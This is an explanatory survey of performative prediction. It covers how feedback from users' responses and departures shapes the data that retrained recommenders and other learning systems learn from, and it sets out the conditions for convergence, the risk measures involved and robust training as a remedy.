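# How learning systems perform over years when their users' preferences change the data they learn from

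## How users' preferences change the data a system learns from

A learning system is a program that fits a statistical model to past examples and uses the model to predict new cases. Music recommenders, speech recognisers, credit scores and chatbots are all learning systems. When a system serves people, its predictions often affect the examples it later learns from, because the people who see the predictions also produce the examples. Their preferences determine whether they stay, which service they use, what they click and which results they keep. The standard theory of learning systems assumes instead that examples come from a fixed source, which the predictions cannot affect.

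Economists studied this problem first. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Machine learning researchers largely ignored the problem until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of performative prediction, which studies learning when deploying a model changes the data it will be judged on. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this history and sets out the field's main definitions.

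### The retraining loop

Operators usually cope by retraining: they gather fresh data under the current model, fit a new model to it, deploy that one and start again. Picture a music service whose model predicts how many minutes a listener will spend on each song, and which puts the songs with the longest predictions at the top of the screen. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, treats a similar case, the watch time of videos, as a sum of two parts. The stable signal is the part that does not depend on the deployed model, such as the item's quality. The rest is the prediction multiplied by a feedback strength, b, which measures how far the outcome moves when the prediction moves by one unit:

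average minutes = stable signal + b × predicted minutes

Suppose a song has a stable signal of 2 minutes and a feedback strength of 0.5. The song is new and the first model predicts only 1 minute of listening, so the song appears low on the screen, and listeners play it for 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 minutes. The operator retrains the model on those logs. The new model predicts 2.5 minutes, the song moves up the screen, and listeners play it for 3.25 minutes. After a second retraining, the model predicts 3.25 minutes and listeners play the song for 3.625. After a third, it predicts 3.625 minutes and they play it for about 3.81. With further retraining, both the prediction and the listening time approach 4 minutes.

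The song never changed. Each model was also wrong from the day it was deployed, even though the operator had just fitted it to new data, because that data showed how people listened under the previous model.

Real feedback loops involve more than retraining. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the YouTube Music homepage, where a ranking model trains continuously on the past four weeks of logs. Items that rank high are seen and played more, and those plays train the next model to rank the same items high. The team tried to help new releases by multiplying their scores at display time, without changing the model. Views of new releases jumped in the first days but returned to normal within a few more, and engagement with them showed no detectable change over two weeks. Retraining was only part of the reason, because the homepage also has rules that demote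 overexposed items, and these acted faster than the model could adapt.

### Five routes from preferences to data

In the song example, people respond to what the service ranks high. The logs can change even if their tastes don't, because a listener who plays whatever is at the top of the screen will play different songs when the ranking changes.

The data also changes when users leave. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native speakers. If the non-native speakers give up, the product receives speech only from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse. The operator can easily miss this because the people with the bad experience no longer appear in the data. Consistent with this, *Stay or Stray* (2026) found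 in the logs of a commercial music platform that close to half of the listeners with mainly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those with mainly popular tastes. That comparison does not establish why they left, and niche listeners may differ from the rest in other ways.

Users who leave a service may go to another, which then receives their data. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that recommends badly for younger users. A newer platform predicts their tastes better, so they spend more time there, and the extra data improves its predictions further. The old platform's predictions for them may deteriorate. Habit can also affect which platform users choose. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each user goes with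 some fixed probability to a platform they prefer out of habit, and otherwise to whichever platform predicts best for them.

Recommendations can change users' tastes and habits. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a small model of boredom in which a viewer's attention next period equals half the present attention plus the quality of the recommended video, and watch time is attention times quality. At a steady quality of 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then halves and stays there, watch time drops to 1 at once, then to 0.75, then to 0.625, and keeps falling towards 0.5. Watch time keeps falling while quality stays the same because the viewer's attention still depends on the quality of earlier videos.

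The remaining route is curation, in which users select the model outputs that enter the next training set. A service that generates music might offer four versions of a track and train the next model on the one the listener saves. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses such a loop both with and without reference data (training data from outside the loop). In this loop, users curate the data while their preferences drift towards what the model produces.

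### Outside drift

Outside drift is change in the data that would have happened without the deployed model, such as when a film makes an old song fashionable or the audience ages. Self-caused shift is change that the model produces. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls these intrinsic and performative drift, and notes that one system can have both.

The effects of outside changes and of the loop are hard to separate because the loop also acts on outside changes. If the film raises our song's stable signal from 2 minutes to 3 when the model is predicting 4, listening rises to 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 minutes, and repeated retraining then raises it to 6. The film accounts for one of the two extra minutes and the loop for the other.

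*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the comparison with "no model" matters. The study simulated two years of music listening and online shopping with monthly retraining, and varied the share of choices that users took from the recommender from none to all. In the music data, users who relied on the recommender more ended with more varied listening, but each user's variety fell over time at every setting. The paper attributes this decline to the feedback loop. However, variety also fell when users took no choices from the recommender, so at least part of the decline must come from the habits written into the simulated users, who drew 40% of the items they considered from their own past favourites.

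### Shift, stable points and optimal points

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes two forms. The inputs can shift, as when under-25s fall from 40% of listeners to 25% while each age group listens as before. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also shift, as when listeners who used to play a song for 2.5 minutes now play it for 3.25. Departures and switching mainly change the inputs, while responses to ranking and changes in taste mainly change the relation.

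The difference matters for retraining. Hardt proves that a change in who uses the system does not alter the best prediction for any given kind of listener, as long as every kind still appears in the data and the model is flexible enough to fit each kind separately. The proof does not cover a model that has to compromise between groups, or one that has lost all its listeners of some kind.

The distribution map is the rule that links each deployed model to the data that results. For the original song, it maps a prediction of 1 minute to average listening of 2.5 minutes, and a prediction of 4 minutes to average listening of 4 minutes. In its basic form the map has no memory, so deploying the same model always yields the same data, which is not true for the bored viewer above.

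Risk is a model's expected loss on a given population. If the loss is squared error, a model that is off by 1 minute for half its listeners and by 3 minutes for the other half has a risk of (1 + 9) / 2 = 5.

A stable point is a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. For the song, the stable point is a prediction of 4 minutes, which results in 4 minutes of listening. Whether retraining reaches the stable point depends on how strong the feedback is.

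An optimal point is the model with the lowest risk on the data its own deployment produces, and it need not be stable. Suppose that prominent placement draws a more mixed audience, so that the variance of listening times, in squared minutes, equals the prediction. At the stable prediction of 4, the average listening time is also 4 minutes, so the risk equals the variance, 4. A prediction of 2 would bring 3 minutes of listening on average. The prediction is 1 minute too low, which adds 1 to the variance of 2 and gives a risk of 3, the lowest possible. This optimal point is not stable, because retraining on the data from that deployment would raise the prediction to 3.

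An operator cannot see this advantage in the logs from the stable point, where a prediction of 2 has a risk of 2² + 4 = 8, twice that of the model in place. The advantage appears only after deployment has moved the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the model to current conditions, from steering, which moves the data to where the loss is lower. Steering here works by making the song less prominent, and a lower risk does not mean that listeners are better off. Because a model's effect on the data appears only after deployment, an operator can check for stability but seldom for optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, confirming a stable point takes only the data that the model induces, whereas confirming an optimal one means comparing it with every other model on the data that each of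 those would induce.

### Three yardsticks of long-term performance

A system's accuracy over the years can be measured by different risks, which can move in opposite directions. Observed-user risk is the average loss on the people who currently use the system. Full-population risk is the average loss on everyone it could serve, including people who left and people who never used it.

In a simple example, 60 of 100 potential listeners have mainstream tastes and play a certain kind of track for 2 minutes, while the other 40 have niche tastes and play it for 6. The model cannot tell the two groups apart, so it must make the same prediction for everyone. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average over the listeners in the data. At the start that is 3.6 minutes, which gives a loss of 2.56 for each mainstream listener and 5.76 for each niche one. Niche listeners begin to leave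 because they are served worse, and the operator retrains the model on those who remain.

| Listeners in the data | Prediction (minutes) | Observed-user risk | Full-population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mainstream, 40 niche | 3.6 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 60 mainstream, 20 niche | 3.0 | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| 60 mainstream, no niche | 2.0 | 0 | 6.40 |

The system eventually looks perfect on the operator's dashboard, because the dashboard covers only the people still using it. Click-through rate, completion rate and average rating all have this weakness, as does the average recommendation quality that *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) defines. Narang and colleagues prove that when users can choose between services, the gap between observed-user risk and full-population risk can be arbitrarily large. Observed-user risk is still a sensible measure for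 an operator who cares only about current subscribers. Anyone who hopes to win back the others, or has a duty to serve them, needs the full-population figure, which requires information about people who are not in the logs.

The third yardstick is whether a stated guarantee still holds. Conformal prediction, for example, puts a range around each prediction and guarantees that the range will contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases. It sets the width of the range using a separate calibration sample, and the guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source as that sample. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows that when the source changes, coverage falls by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any single event. At a distance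 of 0.05, coverage could drop from 90% to 85%.

Larger drops in coverage can easily occur. Suppose that under the first model, listening times for our song follow a bell curve centred on 2.5 minutes, with 90% of them between 1.5 and 3.5. After the operator retrains the model, the song ranks higher and the curve shifts to centre on 3.25. The old range now contains only about 66% of listening times, even though the new model is more accurate. It misses the average by 0.75 minutes, while the first model missed it by 1.5. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the range still provides the promised coverage.

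### The order of work

The operator first identifies the route by which preferences change the data, because each remedy is specific to a route. On YouTube Music, correcting for the advantage an item gets from its screen position raised engagement with music new to the listener by 4.7% but cut engagement with songs released in the past week by 3.4%, so it would have made things worse for an operator worried about new releases. The second step is to work out where the feedback loop leads if nobody intervenes, because a two-week test like YouTube Music's is too short to reveal effects that build up over many retrainings. The operator then measures in the running system how strong the feedback is and how much of the change comes from outside drift, and chooses a remedy after that. The operator has to check the guarantee last, because the remedy also changes the data.

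## Checking whether repeated retraining settles

In the song example, each retraining halved the distance to the stable prediction of 4 minutes. Stronger feedback would have slowed this convergence or prevented it. An operator can often predict whether retraining will settle, and how quickly, from an estimate of the feedback strength and some knowledge of how people respond.

### The original condition

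In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is how far the data moves when the model's parameters move by one unit. The paper measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The fitting procedure adjusts the model according to the slope of the loss. Smoothness is the most that this slope can change when a data point moves by one unit, and curvature is the least that it changes when the parameters move by one unit.

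For a single song and squared error, the loss is (minutes played − minutes predicted)². Moving either number by one minute changes the slope by 2, so smoothness and curvature both equal 2 and cancel. The condition then depends only on the sensitivity, which here is the size of the feedback strength b, so b must lie between −1 and 1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof that the error shrinks. Deploying two versions of a model that differ by one unit produces two distributions that differ by at most the sensitivity, so the slope of the expected loss differs by at most sensitivity × smoothness. Refitting moves each model to the point where its slope is zero, and the curvature limits the distance between those two points to sensitivity × smoothness / curvature. If this ratio is below 1, refitting brings the two versions closer together. When one version is the stable point, it stays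 where it is and the other moves towards it in every round. With a ratio of 0.5, each round removes at least half of the remaining error, and with a ratio of 0.9, at least a tenth. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) constructed an example in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* which proves that retraining is no faster than this in the worst case.

The proof needs a response without jumps, but many real systems act on cutoffs. Suppose the music service features a song whenever the model predicts at most 3 minutes of listening, to help weak songs. Listeners play the song for 4 minutes when the service features it and for 2 minutes otherwise. This system has no stable point. A prediction of 2 minutes leads to 4 minutes of listening, the retrained prediction of 4 leads to 2, and the model alternates between the two forever. If the service instead featured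 songs with predictions above 3 minutes, both 2 and 4 would be stable, and the first model's prediction would determine which one the song settled at.

Such jumps occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, which assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

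The condition also assumes that the operator sees the outcome for everyone. But a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a music service learns little about songs it never shows. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee of convergence. If a model underrates a song enough to hide it, the service collects no listening data on that song, so retraining can't correct the mistake.

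### Strong feedback and the stable signal

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when the ratio is only slightly above 1, finding a single model that is even approximately stable can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists do not expect a fast method for finding one.

These hard cases allow people to respond in complicated ways. Hardt gets further by assuming a simple response, the one behind the song example. Write f for the deployed prediction and split the stable signal into f*, the item's quality on some fixed scale, and a weight a:

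average outcome = a·f* + b·f

The operator chooses the next prediction, v, to minimize the average of

(outcome − v)² + d·v²

The second term is a regularization penalty, which makes large predictions costly, and the operator sets its strength d. At the minimum the slope with respect to v is zero, so

2(v − average outcome) + 2d·v = 0

Solving for v and inserting the average outcome gives the rule for one round of retraining:

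new prediction = (a·f* + b·f) / (1 + d)

At a stable point the new prediction equals the old one, which gives f = a·f* / (1 + d − b). Subtracting the stable point from both sides of the rule shows that each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by b / (1 + d). Retraining therefore settles whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + d. Without a penalty, d is 0 and this is the original condition. By making the penalty large enough, the operator can make retraining settle however strong the feedback is.

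The following cases all have a = 0.2.

| b | d | Prediction settles at | Average outcome there | Error left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2f* | 2f* | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0 | does not settle | none | 150% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.4f* | 0.8f* | 75% |

With b = 0.9 and no penalty, the model ends up accurate. Only 0.2f* of the listening comes directly from the songs' quality, and the other 1.8f* comes from where the predictions place the songs. But every prediction is the same multiple of f*, so the service still ranks the songs by quality. The model settles slowly, and an operator who retrains monthly needs about 22 months to cut the error to a tenth, because 0.9²² is about 0.1. A two-month trial would show only 19% of the eventual change.

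With b = 1.5 and no penalty, the error grows by half each round. Starting from zero, the predictions are 0.2f*, 0.5f*, 0.95f*, 1.6f* and so on. Listening time is limited, so in a real system the response would eventually flatten, but the formula does not show where.

In this case, the formula for the stable point still gives −0.4f*, which would rank the worst songs first. This is a real stable point, but retraining moves away from it. Hardt also shows that an operator can estimate b from successive models and then calculate the stable point without waiting for convergence. This shortcut is useful when b is below 1, but it leads to the reversed ranking when b is above 1.

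A penalty of d = 1 makes the same system settle, and the error falls to a tenth in about eight rounds. The ranking is right, but the model predicts only half the actual listening time, 0.4f* instead of 0.8f*. In general, the prediction settles at 1 / (1 + d) of the outcome, so the operator can multiply it by 1 + d to get an accurate forecast for, say, a royalty budget. Using the corrected number to place songs would undo the penalty and restart the growth.

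The calculation assumes that placement depends on the size of the prediction. A service that only sorts its songs by prediction would show the same screen if every prediction halved. For systems like this, where only the relative size of predictions matters, Hardt analyses normalization, in which the operator rescales all predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. The predictions then approach the right proportions for any positive b, unless they start out exactly reversed. The deviation, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and f*, is multiplied by at most b / (a + b) each round. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.5, this factor is 0.88, so the deviation falls to a tenth of its initial value within about 18 rounds. Normalization also avoids the error in level, because the fitted model, before rescaling, predicts the actual listening time.

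### When feedback differs between items

A correct ranking depends on b being the same for every item. If songs gain different amounts from placement, each has its own b and settles at its stable signal divided by 1 + d − b. For example, without a penalty, a song with a stable signal of 2 minutes and b = 0.2 settles at 2.5 minutes, while a piece of background music with a stable signal of 1.5 minutes and b = 0.5 settles at 3. The background music ranks higher because people who want background music play whatever is at the top. Both predictions are accurate, so checking accuracy would not reveal the problem.

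A penalty reduces this distortion, since b matters less in the division when d is large. With d = 1, the song settles at 1.11 and the background music at 1, which restores the order. The penalty also has to be large enough for the most responsive item, because if one song has a b above 1 + d, its prediction diverges while all the others settle.

Items can also affect one another, because a homepage has limited space. Hardt's theorem covers this case by replacing b with a matrix, and retraining then settles from every starting point only if all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. Suppose two equally good songs compete for one slot. Each gains 0.8 minutes of listening for every minute in its own prediction and loses 0.4 for every minute in the other's. Each song meets the condition on its own, but the gap between them grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 per round, so a difference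 of 0.1 minutes between the first predictions becomes about 0.9 minutes after a year of monthly retraining. Testing one song at a time would miss this growth, which a penalty above 0.2 would prevent.

### Outside drift

In the settings described so far, only the model changes the data. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) add outside drift by treating each round's data as a mixture. Some of the data comes from people who respond to the model, and the rest comes from a source that may change over time, independently of the model.

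The unaffected share dampens the feedback. The original ratio now counts only in proportion to the responsive share, so the condition becomes

(1 − smallest outside share) × sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

A system with a ratio of 1.25 fails the original condition. But if at least 40% of its data always comes from the outside source, the left-hand side falls to 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, and retraining keeps the system under control.

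It cannot settle at one point, though, because the stable point itself moves. Lee and Zrnic therefore compare the deployed model in each round with the stable point of that round and add up the differences in risk. They call this total the regret. They prove that

regret ≤ L / (1 − r) × (initial distance + path length)

where r is the left-hand side of the condition above, L is the most that the risk can change when the model moves by one unit, and the path length is the total distance that the stable point travels. If the outside world stops changing, the path length stops growing and so does the bound on the regret. If the stable point moves equally far every month, the bound grows in proportion to time, which allows a permanent monthly loss.

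That loss can be large in the song model. If b = 0.9 and the stable signal rises by 0.01 minutes a month, the stable point rises by 0.1 minutes a month, and the retrained model ends up trailing it by one minute. But logged listening exceeds the prediction by only 0.1 minutes, because listeners respond to the model's low predictions by playing the song less. An operator who judges the lag by the prediction error would therefore underestimate it tenfold.

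Regular changes are easier to handle. Hardt proves that the model settles into a repeating cycle from any starting point if the stable signal and the feedback also repeat in a cycle, such as the seasons, and the feedback always stays below 1 + d.

Whether a large share of outside data helps depends on how much the outside source changes. Lee and Zrnic simulated this with records of 30,000 credit card holders, in which some people adjusted their details to the model and others, the outside group, did not. When the outside group changed at random each round, retraining did better the faster that group's share shrank. When the outside group stayed fixed, the pattern reversed, and regret was lowest when all the data came from that group. Because the responses were simulated, the experiment confirms the theory's logic but doesn't show how large these effects would be in a real credit market.

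### People who respond late

In the basic theory people respond fully to the latest model before the operator collects new data. Listeners have habits, however, and may take months to notice that a service has improved. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the model. Their condition is stricter:

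sensitivity × (1 + smoothness / curvature) < 1

Sensitivity here limits how much the new data can change in response to both the model and the previous data. With squared error, it has to be below 0.5, whereas the original condition only requires it to be below 1.

An example of theirs shows why. Translated into listening times, it reads

minutes this month = 1 + 0.6 × minutes last month + 0.6 × minutes predicted

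Retraining does not settle here, even though a test of the immediate response would give a feedback strength of only 0.6, which is below 1. Retraining sets the prediction equal to last month's listening, so both terms push in the same direction and the changes grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. If the prediction is instead held one minute higher until habits have adjusted, listening rises by 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.5 minutes. This long-run feedback strength of 1.5 would have to be below 1 for retraining to settle.

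Not every delay makes the condition stricter. Brown and colleagues also study a population of several groups, in which one group responds to the current model, the next to the model before it, and so on. These groups respond late but form no lasting habits, and retraining converges under the original condition, although more slowly. Brown and colleagues caution that an operator has no clear way to verify that a population follows any fixed rule of response, which their guarantees assume.

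### Stability without limits on the response

Farina and Perdomo remove the restrictions on how people respond but obtain a weaker kind of stability. Their result concerns no-regret algorithms, which update a model round by round. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, falls to zero for any sequence of data. Fitting each new model to the entire history has this property if the loss has positive curvature and its slope stays bounded, but fitting only to the latest data does not.

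They prove that the models from such an algorithm form a stable mixture. Suppose the operator keeps all past models and picks one at random for each prediction. On the resulting data, no single model would have had an average loss lower than the mixture's by more than the regret per round. After T rounds of refitting to the whole history, this bound is roughly log(T) / T. The result holds however strongly people respond to the models, and even if their responses change abruptly.

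For the song with the 3-minute cutoff, retraining on the latest data alternates between predictions of 2 and 4 minutes and is always wrong by 2 minutes. Retraining on the whole history brings the prediction close to 3 minutes, the average of all past listening times. The prediction is then wrong by only about 1 minute, and no fixed prediction would do better on the same data. The mixture is stable in the sense that the operator has no reason to switch to another fixed model. However, the data has not settled, because the service keeps adding the song to the featured list and removing it, and listening still jumps between 4 and 2 minutes.

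The theorem also requires the models to stay within a bounded range. With b = 1.5 and no penalty, refitting to the whole history only slows the growth of the predictions, which continues until they reach the edge of that range. The result holds there because the range allows no larger prediction.

A version of the theorem covers data that depends on the entire history of models, including habits and outside drift. It still compares the deployed models with one fixed model, which may be an easy standard to beat over several years of changing tastes. Lee and Zrnic measure regret against a moving stable point. This standard is more demanding, so it requires assumptions about how the data responds to the deployed models.

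### Stable points that make poor models

Retraining can settle on a poor model. In the previous section's example of mainstream and niche listeners, retraining reached a stable point once the niche listeners had left, because further retraining would have changed nothing.

A stable point can be poor even if no users leave. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when the feedback is weak. The distance between them is at most twice the sensitivity, multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the data and divided by the curvature. With moderate feedback, this bound may allow a wide gap. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a problem in which the only stable point has the highest risk of all models. In their example, this happens as soon as the original ratio exceeds one half, but retraining converges up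 to a ratio of 1, so between those values it reliably leads to the worst model.

A small example shows how that can happen. Two groups of listeners, with no real difference between them, each finish a track half the time. But predictions influence them, moving each group's actual finishing rate three quarters of the way from 50% to the predicted rate. If the first model predicts 70% for one group and 30% for the other, the actual rates become 65% and 35%. The next model predicts those rates, and with further retraining both predictions return to 50%. At this stable point, the squared error is 0.25 per listener, the highest that any such model can have. A model that predicted 100% for one group and 0% for the other would produce rates of 87.5% and 12.5%, with an error of 0.125.

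The optimal model halves the error by creating a difference between two groups that had none, and few people would say it serves listeners better.

### Choosing the interval, the penalty and the data window

The operator controls how often to retrain, how strongly to penalize large predictions and how much old data to keep. If people respond to each new model immediately, the process depends on the number of retraining rounds rather than the time elapsed, so retraining more often speeds it up. With b = 0.9, weekly retraining does in 22 weeks what monthly retraining does in 22 months. More frequent retraining also reduces the lag behind outside drift, since less drift accumulates between models.

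Each of those weekly models is trained on less new data, and each deployment costs money. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare greedy deployment, which releases the model after every update, with lazy deployment, which makes many updates on data from one deployed model before releasing the next. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data in total. Greedy deployment works well when the feedback is weak, but lazy deployment converges faster when the feedback is strong.

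Releases are often scarcer than data. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo describe a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They give an algorithm that finds a stable mixture of models in a number of releases roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which is practical for a model with a dozen parameters but not for one with millions. Each tenfold increase in precision adds only a fixed number of releases. If the original ratio is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

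When people respond late, waiting between retrainings saves computation but not time. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants in three groups that learned about the model at different speeds. They compared retraining every round with retraining every third round, when all groups had caught up. Retraining every round always converged in less time, but waiting reduced the number of retrainings at two of the three feedback strengths. At those two strengths, accuracy was high long before the model stopped changing, so an operator who cares only about accuracy may not need to wait for full convergence.

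The penalty should exceed the largest plausible value of b − 1 by some margin, because b is an estimate and retraining converges very slowly near that limit. A larger penalty makes retraining settle faster and, when items differ in their feedback, brings the ranking closer to the stable signal. It also pushes predictions further below actual outcomes, so the operator needs a separate correction wherever the predicted values matter and not just their order.

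How much old data to keep depends on whether the feedback reinforces the model or works against it. Khorsandi and colleagues found that training on a mixture of past data sets helps retraining settle. Averaging the data from the last two rounds raises the ratio up to which convergence is guaranteed from 1 to about 1.155, though this result uses a different measure of how far the data moves. In their simulated credit market, rejected applicants changed some of their details. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused, and longer windows brought smaller further gains. This kind of response probably works against the model, because a detail that applicants can change becomes less informative once the model relies on it.

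Recommendations usually have the opposite kind of feedback, in which a high prediction raises the outcome, and in the song model it is then better to train on less past data. With b = 0.9, the error takes 22 months to fall to a tenth of its initial size when training uses only the last month of data, and about 33 months when it uses the last two. Keeping all past data in equal monthly amounts is far worse. 69% of the error remains after 22 months and 58% after ten years, because the early data produced by the first, poor models never leaves the training set. Hardt finds the same slowdown for language models that train on a growing pool of real and generated text.

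With b = −0.9, as when drivers crowd onto a route because an app predicts it will be fast, the predictions overshoot in alternating directions, so averaging cancels much of the swing. A two-month window cuts the settling time from 22 months to about seven.

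## Detecting and preventing the loss of poorly served users

When poorly served users leave, their group can shrink so much that the next model fits it even less well. This can happen when non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) gave this process its standard model in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They use the term representation disparity for a low average loss combined with a high loss for some small group. To follow the disparity over time, they track the size of each group separately:

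users next period = users now × retention + new arrivals

A group's retention falls as its risk rises. Each period, the operator retrains the model to minimize average loss over current users, without knowing which group each user belongs to or how many groups there are.

### Why an equal split can be unstable

Suppose a music service has a single setting between 0 and 1 for how much unfamiliar music it plays. The ideal setting is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. A listener's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their ideal, retention equals 1 − risk, and 50 new listeners join each group every month. Training to minimize this loss picks the average of the listeners' ideals, which here equals group B's share of the listeners.

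With 200 listeners in each group, the setting is 0.5 and each group's risk is 0.25. Each group keeps 150 listeners and gains 50, so the sizes stay the same. If chance changes the sizes to 210 in group A and 190 in group B, the setting moves to 190 / 400 = 0.475, which raises retention in group A to 77.4% and lowers it in group B to 72.4%. A month later the groups have about 213 and 188 listeners, and a month after that about 216 and 185.

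The gap between groups A and B grows by about 25% a month, from 20 listeners to 25 and then 31. In the first month, 15 of the original 20 carry over because each group keeps about three quarters of its members. The new setting also raises retention by about 2.5 percentage points in A and lowers it by about the same amount in B, so A keeps 5 more listeners and B keeps 5 fewer, which adds 10 to the gap.

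| Month | Group A | Group B | Setting | B's retention | Observed-user risk | Risk on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 190 | 0.48 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 232 | 171 | 0.42 | 67% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 299 | 125 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 676 | 61 | 0.08 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

After 20 months the operator sees 84% more listeners and a much lower observed-user risk. But listeners of both kinds still arrive in equal numbers, and the risk on that equal mix has risen by about two thirds. Some group B listeners are always in the data, but by the end most of them are newcomers, few of whom stay for a second month.

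Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general test for this instability. If several groups are equally large and have the same risk, the split between them is unstable when

coupling × retention slope / number of groups > 1 − retention

The retention slope is how much retention falls when risk rises by one unit. Coupling measures how strongly a change in the mix of users shifts the groups' risks after the operator retrains the model. In the music example, both equal 1, so the left-hand side is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.25.

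An operator therefore needs to know how steeply retention falls as risk rises, as well as the level of retention. Suppose most departures have nothing to do with the service, and retention equals 0.8 − 0.2 × risk. The equilibrium is still 200 listeners in each group with 75% retention, but a gap of 20 now shrinks to 17 in a month. Bringing the groups' ideals closer helps less. If the ideals are 0 and 0.2 and retention is again 1 − risk, the gap still grows, but only by 1% a month, so it takes about 70 months to double.

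If the loss function were absolute instead of squared distance, the setting would be the median listener's ideal. It would jump to 0 as soon as group A had one more listener than group B, and no relation between risk and retention could make the equal split stable.

A system can lose a group of users even when a single model would suit everyone. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that one straight boundary could classify accurately. Chance fluctuations still caused training that minimised average loss to favour one group, and in most runs accuracy for the other fell quickly after about 300 rounds.

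### Robust training

One remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data within a set limit. The operator sets this limit by choosing the smallest group share to protect, say 20%. The limit allows all the weight to fall on any group of at least that size, so the worst-case average loss is never lower than the average loss of any such group. Reducing it therefore lowers an upper bound on all their average losses. The operator doesn't need to know who is in which group. In practice, training ignores every example whose loss is below some threshold and minimizes the average squared amount by which the other losses exceed it.

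In the music example, the least favourable reweighting puts all the weight on the group with the higher risk. Robust training with a protected share of 20% therefore keeps the setting at 0.5 as long as neither group falls below about 6% of listeners. Both groups then retain 75% of their listeners, and a gap of 20 between them shrinks to 15 and then to 11.

With robust training, the service also stays at 400 listeners, whereas average-loss training reaches 736 after 20 months. An operator who counts only subscribers would prefer average-loss training, even though it loses group B. The argument for robust training here is that the operator has a duty to serve both groups, or some reason to value a varied audience.

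Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group stays above the protected share indefinitely if its risk remains low enough, though they concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice. The guarantee also requires the group's share of newcomers to exceed the protected share, so it doesn't cover a group whose members rarely sign up.

In the simulation with the straight boundary, robust training held accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues then tested robust training on people, using autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets. Five systems used average-loss training and five used robust training, with 10% to 90% of the tweets in African-American English. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 1,000 participants each retyped ten tweets using one of the systems. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system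 again. The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated retraining.

For the tweets in African-American English, switching from average-loss training to robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the other tweets. If those retention rates held in every period, the average stay would double from 3.3 periods to 6.7. But the study measured retention by a yes-or-no answer after a short task and did not observe anyone leaving a service. Participants also typed in the dialect they were given, whatever they spoke themselves.

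Under robust training, the minority group was also more satisfied than the majority, although the training aimed only to limit its training loss. Participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, but the training loss did not account for this preference. Limiting a group's training loss may therefore not address the reasons its members leave.

### The cost in accuracy and the problem of outliers

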